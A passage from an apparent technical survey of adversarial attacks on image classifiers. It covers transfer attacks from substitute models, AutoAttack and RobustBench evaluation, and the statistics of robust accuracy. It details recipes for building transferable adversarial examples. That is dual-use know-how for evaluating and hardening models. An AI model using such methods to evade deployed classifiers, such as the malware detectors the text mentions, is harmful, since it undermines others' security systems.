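LGC still leads in targeted attacks, but both versions of CGBA have smaller medians in untargeted ones. The untargeted results also suggest that measuring robustness with labels alone can be misleading. Judging by CGBA, the defended model is no more robust than the undefended one, and judging by LGC it is less robust. This is probably because the undefended model has much closer adversarial examples that neither attack finds within 10,000 queries. White-box attacks on undefended ImageNet networks did find medians of 0.3 to 0.4.

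On adversarially trained models, the other attacks' reported advantages are smaller or hard to check. In the curves Xu and colleagues present, their attacks do best, but one of them, PARS-OPT, used an adversarially trained substitute model. On adversarially trained WideResNets, under L∞ and a limit of 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of the ImageNet images and RayS on 44.5%. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 21.0% and 20.5%, a difference of one image in 200.

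GuidedRay's relative lead grew on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, but success rates were very low. At ε = 0.03, it reached the chosen class on 5.7% of the images within 5,000 queries, compared with 1.3% for the best of the other attacks. Yuan and colleagues left RayS out of this test. They also ran no white-box attack on the same images and target classes, so the result can't show how many of the remaining 94.3% had an adversarial example that GuidedRay missed.

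## Attacks transferred from substitute models

Unlike score-based and label-only attacks, a transfer attack can search without querying the attacked model. The attacker runs a white-box search on a substitute model, saves the resulting image and submits it to the attacked model. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to get malware past a classifier they can't query. Without feedback from the attacked model, the attacker has to choose the number of iterations and the final image using only results on the substitute. Those results are a poor basis for this choice because almost every candidate fools the substitute.

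### Why an attack carries over

An attack can transfer even when the substitute's gradient agrees only weakly with the attacked model's. Suppose a perturbation changes every input value by ε, following the signs of the substitute's gradient, and all entries of the attacked model's gradient have the same size. If 55% of the signs match, the 45% that don't cancel most of the effect, leaving a tenth of what it would be if all of them matched. On a 224 by 224 ImageNet image with gradient entries of size 0.01 and ε = 16/255, the full effect is about 94, so a tenth of it still closes a logit gap of 9.

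In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) attribute transfer to different models learning similar decision boundaries around the same image. But each model also has small error regions of its own, and if a search on the substitute ends in one of these, the resulting image may not fool the attacked model. They compare this to overfitting, with the substitute as the training data and the attacked model as the test data.

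In experiments on 1,000 ImageNet images with an L∞ limit of 16/255, ten iterations of I-FGSM (PGD without a random start) fooled the substitute, Inception v3, on 100% of the images, and FGSM fooled it on 72.3%. FGSM transferred better to Inception v4, fooling it on 28.2% of the images, compared with 22.8% for I-FGSM. The transfer success of I-FGSM fell gradually as the number of iterations increased from one to ten.

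Overfitting may not be the whole explanation, because the longer search also produced smaller perturbations. Its step size was ε divided by the number of iterations. With ten steps of 1.6 brightness levels, a value that moves up seven times and down three times ends 6.4 levels from its original, whereas FGSM moves it by the full 16. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) found that larger steps helped several attacks that use momentum, and that most of the seven attacks it tested initially improved with more iterations.

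Targeted attacks can need far more than ten iterations. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), one attack computed on a ResNet-50 made Inception v3 predict the chosen class for 1.4% of the images after ten iterations and 5.7% after 100, then levelled off. The paper's own method, which looks for regions where the loss stays high all around the image, raised the success rate to 14.6% after 100 iterations and 17.1% after 400.

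### Momentum

Dong and colleagues' remedy, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), follows a running sum of gradients instead of the latest one:

g_{k+1} = μ g_k + ∇L(x_k) / ‖∇L(x_k)‖₁

x_{k+1} = P(x_k + α × sign(g_{k+1}))

The sum starts at zero, and P is the projection from PGD. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm keeps one large gradient from dominating the sum. The experiments used ε = 16/255, ten iterations, α = 1.6/255 and μ = 1.

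Here is the second update for an image with three values. The first normalised gradient was (0.5, −0.3, 0.2), so the first update moved the values by (+1.6, −1.6, +1.6) brightness levels. The new gradient is (−2, −1, 5), with an L1 norm of 8.

- Dividing by 8 gives (−0.25, −0.125, 0.625).
- Adding the first gradient gives (0.25, −0.425, 0.825).
- The signs are (+, −, +), so the total change becomes (+3.2, −3.2, +3.2).

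I-FGSM would use only the new gradient and move the first value back to where it started. With momentum, the value changes direction only if the later gradients outweigh the earlier ones. When the decay factor μ is 1, the first gradient counts as much as the latest, whereas APGD carries over only a quarter of its previous move.

The table gives attack success rates with Inception v3 as the substitute.

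| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

The attack transferred best when μ was about 1. Dong and colleagues found that its successive updates were closer in direction than those of I-FGSM, which may help the search leave regions where only the substitute makes errors. They also note that steadier directions give perturbations a larger L2 norm, so part of the gain may come from using more of the permitted change.

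### Averaging gradients around the image

Variance tuning tries to make the gradient less dependent on the exact image. It samples random points near the current image and computes

V(x) = average gradient at the sampled points − ∇L(x)

The attack then replaces ∇L(x) with ∇L(x) + V(x) in the momentum rule. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the method in this form, in which the gradient at x cancels and leaves the average gradient around the image.

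In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested whether variance tuning has any benefit beyond averaging gradients. Variance tuning computes about 20 gradients per iteration, so they compared it with a baseline that averages the same number of gradients from copies of the image with random noise added. The baseline's adversarial examples transferred slightly better.

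Input transformations also change the image before each gradient computation:

gradient = average over i of ∇L(f(T_i(x)), y)

Each T_i is a transformation, and the attacker takes the gradient with respect to the original pixels. The older methods differ mainly in the transformation:

- The diverse inputs method (DIM) resizes the image at random and pads it back to a fixed size.
- The translation-invariant method (TIM) shifts the image, or approximates this more cheaply by blurring the gradient.
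- The scale-invariant method (SIM) averages over copies with scaled pixel values.
- Admix adds a small share of an image from another class.

Li and colleagues combined such transformations and computed only one gradient per iteration. They used each of ten ImageNet networks in turn as the substitute for attacks on the other nine, with an L∞ limit of 8/255 and 100 iterations. Average accuracy was 91.58% under I-FGSM and 42.42% under their best combination, which used random noise, resizing, shifting, a form of momentum and random removal of patches from the perturbation. Changing the form of momentum changed the result by at most 0.04 points.

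More transformations didn't always strengthen the attack, and adding Admix raised accuracy to 44.11%. Li and colleagues suspect that the combined changes made the images too unlike natural ones. Even resizing alone hurts transfer in some settings, and *The Scissors Effect* (2026) offers a guideline for setting it.

### Using several substitutes

A perturbation that fools several models at once is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. Dong and colleagues average the logits of K substitutes and compute cross-entropy on the result:

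combined logits = w₁ z⁽¹⁾(x) + … + w_K z⁽ᴷ⁾(x), with weights that add up to 1

An attack on several substitutes can average their logits, probabilities or losses. With three substitutes, MI-FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 87.9% of the images when it averaged logits, 83.3% when it averaged probabilities and 81.9% when it averaged losses. With the best single substitute, it fooled Inception v3 on 69.8%. Each iteration needs a forward and a backward pass through every substitute, so using three models takes about three times as much computation as using one.

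Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 38.3% for MI-FGSM with a ResNet-50 as the substitute, and 66.8% for a basic attack with four convolutional networks as substitutes. But both averages include the substitutes, which the attacks fool almost every time. On the nine models that neither attack used as a substitute, the averages are 27.7% and 52.2%, so using four networks still nearly doubled the success rate.

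### Changing backpropagation or the features under attack

Other remedies change how the attacker computes the substitute's gradient. In a residual network, each block adds a correction to its input, so the gradient can flow back either directly or through the correction. The skip gradient method (SGM) reduces the part that flows through the correction. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and then block the gradient. Linear backpropagation (LinBP) leaves the forward pass unchanged but lets the gradient through these units on the backward pass.

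Feature attacks target a middle layer instead of the logits, because different models may have more in common there. The feature importance-aware attack (FIA) masks random pixels in several copies of the image and averages the gradients with respect to the layer's features. It then minimises the sum of the features weighted by these averages, which suppresses the features that supported the correct class.

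How much these methods help depends on the attack they are added to. With a ResNet-50 as the substitute, Li and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 87.79% under I-FGSM and 68.48% when they added FIA. Their combination of transformations reduced accuracy to 35.70%, but adding FIA raised it to 38.22%, making the attack slightly weaker. SGM still helped, lowering accuracy to 31.97%.

LinBP's effect depended on the substitute model. Adding it to the same combination lowered average accuracy from 33.64% to 18.81% with a ConvNeXt-B substitute but raised it from 52.98% to 90.10% with an EfficientNetV2-M.

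### Transfer between convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network processes an image with small filters, while a vision transformer splits it into patches and relates them to each other. Wang and colleagues tested more than 100 transfer attacks within and across these families, on 1,000 ImageNet-type images at an L∞ limit of 16/255. The table gives untargeted success rates for some of these attacks. MEF searches for flat regions of the loss, OPS combines transformations with random perturbations, and TGR and ATT adjust gradients inside a transformer.

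| Attack | Substitute | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | ResNet-50 | white-box | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM | ResNet-50 | white-box | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| MI-FGSM with variance tuning | ResNet-50 | white-box | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 53.5% |
| DIM | ResNet-50 | white-box | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| Admix | ResNet-50 | white-box | 79.9% | 67.7% | 32.5% | 58.2% |
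| MEF | ResNet-50 | white-box | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | ResNet-50 | white-box | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |
| TGR | ViT | 57.9% | 80.3% | 61.4% | white-box | 75.1% |
| ATT | ViT | 61.1% | 79.7% | 63.0% | white-box | 81.6% |

Every attack transferred from the ResNet-50 did worse on the two transformers, ViT and Swin, than on VGG-16, though the gap was almost zero with OPS. The last two rows use different attacks from the rest, so they don't show which direction of transfer is easier.

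Li and colleagues ran the same attack in both directions between convolutional networks and transformers, with perturbations limited to 8/255. With a ResNet-50 as the substitute, the accuracy of four transformers fell to between 36.82% and 48.32%. With the transformer ViT-B as the substitute, the accuracy of five convolutional networks fell to between 28.32% and 37.24%. The ResNet-50 was a much better substitute for attacking VGG-19, whose accuracy it reduced to 2.72%, so a test limited to older convolutional networks would have favoured it. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) also found transformers to be better substitutes for attacks on Mixer and ResMLP, which use neither convolutions nor the transformer's attention.

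Targeted transfer is much harder, even with 300 iterations. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, maximising the target's logit on the ResNet-50 succeeded on 22.8% of the images against VGG-16 and 2.4% against ViT. The best attack, which learns its combination of transformations, reached 80.5% and 41.5%. Against an adversarially trained model, every attack except OPS had a success rate of 0.3% or less. The 45.2% reported for OPS may be an error, because it is more than twice that attack's rate against the undefended VGG-16.

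### Matching the defence of the attacked model

Most of these tests use undefended substitutes. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied what changes when the substitute is defended. They collected 71 defended CIFAR-10 models and 21 defended ImageNet models from RobustBench and ranked them by their accuracy under white-box AutoAttack. They used the worst, median and best model for each dataset as the defended substitutes. After removing these and a few models that didn't work with every attack, they attacked 66 defended and 12 undefended CIFAR-10 models, and 17 defended and 68 undefended ImageNet models. The L∞ limits were 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

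The table gives the percentage of images that the attacked models misclassified, averaged over nine attacks.

| Attacked models | No attack | Undefended substitutes | Worst defended | Median defended | Best defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5.98% | 77.41% | 20.70% | 26.83% | 28.21% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.28% | 14.82% | 19.43% | 21.28% | 20.55% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.22% | 57.43% | 29.58% | 32.38% | 31.97% |
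| ImageNet, defended | 28.34% | 30.04% | 31.75% | 32.56% | 32.72% |

Attacks transferred best when the substitute and the attacked model were both defended or both undefended. For defended models, the choice of substitute mattered most with a variance-tuning attack on CIFAR-10, which added 3.40 points of error with undefended substitutes and 17.19 with the median defended substitute. Djilani and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they ran BASES with robust substitutes.

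LGV was an exception, since it worked well against undefended CIFAR-10 models even when the substitute was defended. It trains the substitute further at a high learning rate, and Fenaux and colleagues suspect that this destroys the substitute's robustness.

They also tested ten more CIFAR-10 substitutes, from the least to the most robust, and concluded that a substitute's degree of robustness matters little. Its correlations with transfer success were between −0.5 and 0.5, but ten models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

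Because matching helps the attacker, Fenaux and colleagues argue that a defender gains by hiding whether a model is defended, but they calculate that the gain is at most 1.04 percentage points. If the attacker can choose among all nine attacks, the gain is zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

Even with a matching substitute, transfer attacks miss many of a model's errors. The best transfer attack left the 66 defended CIFAR-10 models with an average accuracy of 70.53%. White-box AutoAttack left only 67.40% on the ten leading models that Xie and colleagues tested, and most of the 66 are probably less robust than those ten. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that a model can withstand a transfer attack simply because its weaknesses differ from the substitute's.

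### Why published transfer results are hard to compare

The ImageNet tests described here used L∞ limits (ε) of 16/255, 8/255 and 4/255. Dong and colleagues found that transfer success rose roughly in proportion to ε, so the choice of limit alone can produce large differences in success rates. The ranking of attacks can change too. OPS was much more successful than Admix at 16/255, but in the 4/255 test by Fenaux and colleagues, undefended ImageNet models misclassified 71.09% of the images under Admix and 67.96% under OPS. The two tests also used different models, so ε may not be the only cause.

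As in white-box tests, differences between attacks can be hard to see on undefended models. Adversarial examples made with plain AutoAttack on undefended substitutes caused 96.57% error on undefended CIFAR-10 models, slightly more than Admix, even though AutoAttack was not designed for transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that the common ImageNet test, which uses an undefended ResNet-50 as the substitute, can overestimate transfer because high success rates can also come from a lucky choice of substitute.

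Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success, even if the model already misclassified it before the attack. Their adversarially trained model misclassified 39.7% of the images under I-FGSM and 40.6% under MI-FGSM, and few attacks produced much higher rates. The model probably made most of these errors before the attack too.

Many papers avoid this problem by keeping only images that all their models classify correctly. Dong and colleagues chose 1,000 such images for seven models, and Li and colleagues chose 5,000 for ten models. This makes comparisons between attacks within one paper fairer, but it probably leaves out images close to a decision boundary, which are the easiest to attack. The selection also changes with each added model, so success rates from two papers are measured on different images.

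In a real transfer attack, the attacker can't tune the method on the target model. Li and colleagues tuned each method on 500 separate images, but used the same models they attacked in their main comparison. They therefore repeated the test on 15 other models and reached mostly the same conclusions.

Two attacks that run for the same number of iterations can require different amounts of computation; variance tuning, for example, adds computation to each iteration. Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks by running time, since an attack with faster iterations can run more of them in the same time.

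The attacked system may alter the image before classifying it, which can weaken the attack. When Li and colleagues restored each model's usual resizing and cropping, average accuracy on adversarial images made with I-FGSM on a ResNet-50 rose from 86.16% to 87.79%. Rounding pixels to whole brightness levels can also weaken an attack, so Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them.

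## Running AutoAttack and reporting robust accuracy

Every search described so far fails on some model that another search breaks. A tester with full access to a model therefore runs several searches and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail on it. The standard combination is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. It fixes every setting in advance, so the user supplies only the model, the test images, the norm and ε.

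### The four attacks and their cost

AutoAttack first classifies the unchanged images and sets aside those the model gets wrong, which count as errors. The others go through four attacks in this order:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, one run of 100 iterations.
2. APGD with the targeted DLR loss, nine runs of 100 iterations, one for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
3. Targeted FAB, nine runs of 100 iterations against the same nine classes.
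4. Square Attack, one run of 5,000 queries.

Each attack runs only on the images that the previous attacks failed to break. The order affects the total compute but, apart from random variation, not the robust accuracy, because an image counts as broken if any attack breaks it.

An image that survives all four attacks needs 9,727 passes. APGD uses two passes per iteration, FAB uses three per iteration plus three at the end of each run, and Square Attack uses one per query.

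| Attack | Calculation | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 × 2 | 200 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 9 × 100 × 2 | 1,800 |
| FAB, targeted | 9 × (100 × 3 + 3) | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 × 1 | 5,000 |
| Total | | 9,727 |

The average over a test set is lower because images drop out once an attack succeeds on them. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues counted an average of 6,683 passes per image for an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. About 67.8% of the images survived both APGD attacks, so FAB should add 0.678 × 2,727 = 1,849 passes to the average and Square Attack 0.678 × 5,000 = 3,390. The measured increases were 1,850 and 3,393. More robust models therefore take longer to test. On an undefended model, the attacks succeed on nearly all images within the first 200 passes.

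### Why diversity matters

Croce and Hein also ran each attack separately on the full test set. The table shows the robust accuracy of three CIFAR-10 defences under each attack and under the combination.

| Defence | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
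| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Kim and Wang | 91.51% | 56.64% | 35.93% | 35.41% | 61.30% | 34.22% |

On the model by Pang and colleagues, targeted APGD makes up for the failure of cross-entropy described in the section on loss functions.

FAB found no adversarial examples for the model by Xiao and colleagues. This model's output jumps as the input changes, so a linear estimate of the boundary is of little use. Square Attack needs no such estimate and did best. Still, out of 10,000 images, it missed 194 that one of the APGD attacks broke.

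None of the attacks fails as completely on the model by Kim and Wang, and two of them give nearly the same robust accuracy. But they succeed on partly different images, and the four attacks together broke 119 more images than the best single attack. Robust accuracy under several attacks must therefore be computed image by image. Taking the lowest of the four separate figures would give 35.41% instead of 34.22%.

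### The 2020 study

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models, 43 trained for L∞ robustness and six for L2. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than originally reported for all but one model. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Some of the original papers used only part of the test set, so the choice of images may explain small differences, but it can't explain those of 10 points or more.

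The next table shows each attack's results when run alone. The last column gives the largest gap on any model between that attack's result and the best single attack's result.

| Attack | Models with a lower figure than the original paper | Worst failure, in points |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 45 of 49 | under 12 |
| FAB, targeted | 39 of 49 | 59 |
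| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 |

Targeted APGD is the most reliable of the four attacks and the best choice for a tester who can run only one. Nine of Square Attack's 17 successes came on MNIST, where it beat the published figure for every model.

The one exception was a CIFAR-10 model by Qin and colleagues, whose robust accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in the original paper. The original evaluation used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations. At two passes per iteration, that is 72,000 passes for an image that survives, more than seven times AutoAttack's maximum.

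Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

### Are FAB and Square Attack worth their cost?

FAB and Square Attack account for 79% of the computation in a full AutoAttack run. Melis and colleagues measured what the two attacks contribute on the WideResNet and on a sparse ResNet-18 whose defence obscures its gradients. Their reported success rates appear to include images the models already misclassified, so subtracting them from 100% gives the robust accuracy shown in the table. The perturbation limit was 8/255 in L∞.

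| After | WideResNet, robust accuracy | Average passes | ResNet-18, robust accuracy | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 71.4% | 196 | 34.4% | 142 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 67.8% | 1,440 | 23.3% | 610 |
| FAB | 67.8% | 3,290 | 23.3% | 1,210 |
| Square Attack | 67.8% | 6,683 | 13.7% | 1,766 |

On the WideResNet, the last two attacks used more than 5,000 passes per image and caused no new misclassifications. On two other adversarially trained models, they caused at most one more per 1,000 images. But on the ResNet-18, Square Attack caused misclassifications on 96 images where the other three attacks had failed.

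Melis and colleagues conclude that running the full AutoAttack sequence isn't worth the computing time for models that don't obscure their gradients. This is sensible advice during development but riskier for a published result, because the tester often doesn't know beforehand whether a new defence obscures its gradients, and Square Attack is the part of the sequence most likely to reveal that it does.

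Random variation between runs seems to matter little. When Melis and colleagues turned AutoAttack's random starts and its averaging of gradients on and off, the final L∞ result changed by at most two images in 1,000 on the three adversarially trained models and by five on the ResNet-18.

### RobustBench and its leaders

Croce and colleagues admit a defence to RobustBench only if it meets three conditions:

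- Its gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero.
- Its forward pass contains no randomness.
- Its forward pass doesn't run an optimisation loop.

Their reason is that defences which break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust. They exempt defences with provable guarantees.

A model accepted to the leaderboard can still be less robust than its AutoAttack score indicates, so the leaderboard also lists the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure any valid attack has produced. Anyone can submit a stronger evaluation. An early version of RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed a best known robust accuracy of 52.81% for the model by Qin and colleagues and 65.87% for the top entry, compared with 65.88% under AutoAttack for the top entry.

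RobustBench's model tables currently have these leaders:

| Dataset and limit | Leading model | No attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | Swin-L trained with MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |

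More robust models than these may exist. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, claims that adding a new final layer to the model by Bartoldson and colleagues raises its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.1% to 76.4%. Wang acknowledges that the layer obscures gradients and designed an attack to account for this. The result is self-reported, and RobustBench's tables don't include it, so 73.71% is the safer figure to cite.

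### Why VanillaBench names a different leader

Bunzel compares RobustBench's models with undefended ones and names a different leader on both datasets. Bunzel reports that the most robust models under L∞ are versions of MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after adversarial training, with robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. RobustBench's model tables list the same two models at 73.10% and 58.92%.

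The two sources probably differ because they use different columns. Bunzel uses AutoAttack accuracy, whereas RobustBench's tables appear to give the best known accuracy. The same difference occurs for the leading MeanSparse model on each of Bunzel's four tracks. The table also shows the model that each MeanSparse model appears to be built on, which has the same architecture and almost the same accuracy without an attack.

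| Track | Original model | MeanSparse, VanillaBench | MeanSparse, RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

MeanSparse improves every model by 1.6 to 2.6 points in the VanillaBench figures, but makes every model worse by 0.4 to 0.6 points in RobustBench's. If the explanation is right, AutoAttack ranked the models in the wrong order on all four tracks, and a stronger evaluation removed the whole gain. Anyone comparing defences should therefore use the best known accuracy and check which column a cited figure comes from.

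Some of the other differences can't be explained by the choice of column. Bunzel's figure captions give a range of 27% to 64% for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but RobustBench lists 17 models above 64%, and Bunzel's own text gives 75.28% for the best one. According to one caption, no CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% accuracy without an attack, but the paper's overview gives an average of 87.49%. The captions are evidently wrong, so it's better to use the numbers in the tables and text.

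### How precise is a measured robust accuracy?

Even if an attack found every adversarial example, the result would depend on which images were in the test. For a robust accuracy p measured on n randomly chosen images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of samples give a figure within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. For p = 60%, the margins are:

| Test images | Standard error, in points | 95% margin, in points |
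|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 | ±13.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | ±3.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | ±1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | ±1.0 |

These margins estimate how far accuracy on the test images may differ from accuracy on all similar images. A run on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images has no sampling error if the goal is only to measure accuracy on those images. The margins also don't account for adversarial examples that the attack missed, so the true robust accuracy is more likely to lie below the interval than above it.

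Measured robust accuracy can vary with the sample of test images. For an adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50 from 2019, Croce and Hein measured 27.6% on 1,000 images, while RobustBench lists 29.22% on 5,000 images for what appears to be the same model. The smaller sample has a margin of error of ±2.8 points, so chance alone could explain the difference. Both evaluations of the CIFAR-10 network from the same source used the full test set and gave 49.25%.

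Comparisons between two models are more precise when both face the same images, because images that both withstand, or both fail on, cancel out. If b images are robust only for the first model and c only for the second, the difference in robust accuracy is (b − c)/n and its standard error is about

√(b + c)/n

Suppose two models have robust accuracies of 60% and 58% on the same 1,000 images, where b = 35 images are classified correctly under attack by only the first model and c = 15 by only the second. The difference is 2 points with a margin of ±1.4, so it is probably real. With two separate samples of 1,000 images, the margin would be ±4.3 points, and the same difference could easily be due to sampling.

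Even a paired comparison can't reliably rank two models when the difference between them is very small. The top two ImageNet models on RobustBench are 0.12 points apart, or six images in 5,000. If they disagree on 300 images, the margin of error on that difference is ±34 images, so their order could easily reverse on a different sample.

If a second attack on the same model breaks ten images that the first missed, the robust accuracy measured with the first attack was certainly too high by at least ten images on that test set.

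A fixed subset such as RobustBench's is good for comparing models, but it can raise or lower all their scores together. Xie and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on eleven leading ImageNet models. For nine of them, their figures are 1.8 to 2.8 points lower than RobustBench's for what appear to be the same models. RobustBench's 5,000 images may be slightly easier than average. But the gap is larger than chance usually produces at that sample size, so differences in preprocessing or software may also contribute. Figures from the two sources shouldn't appear in one ranking.

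### What shortcuts do to the result

Testing fewer images saves time but makes the measured robust accuracy less precise, so it may be too high or too low. Taking fewer attack steps also saves time, but it weakens the attack, so the measured robust accuracy tends to be too high.

The RobustBench instructions by Croce and colleagues include a quick example that runs two APGD attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 images, using a model whose full AutoAttack robust accuracy is 59.53%. The model classified 46 of the 50 images correctly before the attacks, and 26 remained correct afterward, giving a robust accuracy of 52.0%. This is more than seven points below the full result, even though the test is weaker, because of the 50 images chosen. The example is meant to show how the software works, and such a result is unsuitable for reporting.

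Cutting the white-box attacks from 100 iterations to 40 reduces the total number of passes by only 29%, from 9,727 to 6,907. The two APGD attacks take 800 passes instead of 2,000 and FAB takes 1,107 instead of 2,727, but Square Attack still takes 5,000. APGD's schedule also shrinks, so the phase with the longest steps lasts nine iterations instead of 22. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, plain PGD gave a robust accuracy 1.4 points higher with 40 steps than with 100. The size of the error varies between models, so a correction factor wouldn't work.

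A tester with little computing time does better to run the full attack on 1,000 randomly chosen images than to weaken the attack. On CIFAR-10, this reduces computation by 90%, and the tester can calculate the resulting margin of error.

### A test set of a million images

A larger test set reduces the sampling error further. Xie and colleagues built CC1M, a test set of one million images, from CC3M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. They removed pictures without meaningful content, such as random icons, and placeholders for missing images. They then scored how unusual each remaining image was, using the features of CLIP, a network trained on images and text, and kept the million images with scores closest to the median.

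These images have no ImageNet labels, so Xie and colleagues use each model's own prediction on the unchanged image as the correct answer. They call this measure relative robustness. If a model labels a dog "wolf" both before and after the attack, the image counts as robust, although ordinary robust accuracy would count it as an error.

Xie and colleagues report a significant gap in relative robustness between CC1M and the ImageNet test set. With a million images, CC1M has a sampling margin of only about ±0.1 points, so sampling error there can't explain a large gap. The difference more likely comes from the kind of images. CC1M therefore tests how well robustness carries over to other images, rather than measuring robust accuracy on ImageNet more precisely. They also selected images near the median, which excluded unusual images that a deployed model would still encounter.

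### Faster and automatically built ensembles

Adaptive AutoAttack speeds up the standard test by adapting the starting direction of its searches and by discarding some images during the attack to concentrate on the others. Discarded images count as robust, so the result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, but it is too high if the attack discards an image that would have been misclassified after more steps.

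AutoAE automatically chooses which attacks to include in an ensemble. It starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack and iteration count that break the most additional images per iteration. Suppose three attacks, run for the same number of iterations, break 300, 280 and 60 of 1,000 images. AutoAE adds the first attack. If the second breaks only 10 of the images that the first missed and the third breaks 40 of them, AutoAE adds the third next, even though it is by far the weakest alone. This rule favors the diversity that made AutoAttack effective on Kim and Wang's model.

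The attacks this rule selects depend on the models used to build the ensemble. On ordinary adversarially trained models, Square Attack would find almost no additional adversarial examples with its 5,000 queries, so the rule would probably exclude it. The ensemble could then fail to find adversarial examples for a new defence that obscures its gradients.

*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* proposes a single attack that temporarily enlarges the search space. In tests on 105 robust models, it reportedly had higher success rates than AutoAttack with 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes. A full AutoAttack run uses 7,827 forward and 1,900 backward passes, so these ratios would correspond to about 204 forward and 119 backward passes, which is close to the number in a single APGD run.

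These alternatives, like the PMA+ combination from the section on loss functions, are useful during development and as additions to a final test. AutoAttack is still worth running for a published result, because hundreds of existing robust accuracy figures come from it and a new model's figure should be comparable to them.

### Are AutoAttack's images too easy to detect?

Some critics object that AutoAttack's adversarial images are unrealistic because a simple detector can recognise them. The GreedyPixel tests showed that most of its L∞ changes are exactly +ε or −ε, a regular pattern that natural images don't have. A system that rejects such images might be safe from AutoAttack even if its classifier has a robust accuracy of zero.

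A test image counts toward robust accuracy only if the classifier is correct on every image in the norm ball around it, so AutoAttack needs to find just one error. AutoAttack isn't designed to hide the perturbation, because the model under test has no detector. If the system does have one, an adversarial image succeeds only if the classifier gets it wrong and the detector accepts it. An attacker who knows about the detector can include its output in the attack loss and search for images that meet both conditions. A high detection rate on standard AutoAttack images doesn't show that such a search would fail.

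AutoAttack's success rate on a classifier alone doesn't predict how often the same images would get past a complete system. Anyone who claims that a detector adds protection should attack the classifier and detector together and report the combined result.

### What to report

A robust accuracy is useful to others if they can tell what was measured and repeat it. A report should include:

- **The images.** State the dataset, the number of images, how the tester chose them and any resizing or cropping. For a subset, publish the list.
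- **The norm and exact ε.** RobustBench marks entries that use 0.031 instead of 8/255, because 0.031 is only about 7.9/255.
- **Accuracy with and without the attack, over all test images.** For an attack success rate, give the denominator too.
- **The accuracy of an undefended model with the same architecture.** Bunzel found that defended L∞ models were on average 7.6 points less accurate than such a model on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet, though many of the CIFAR-10 comparisons used a similar architecture instead of the same one.
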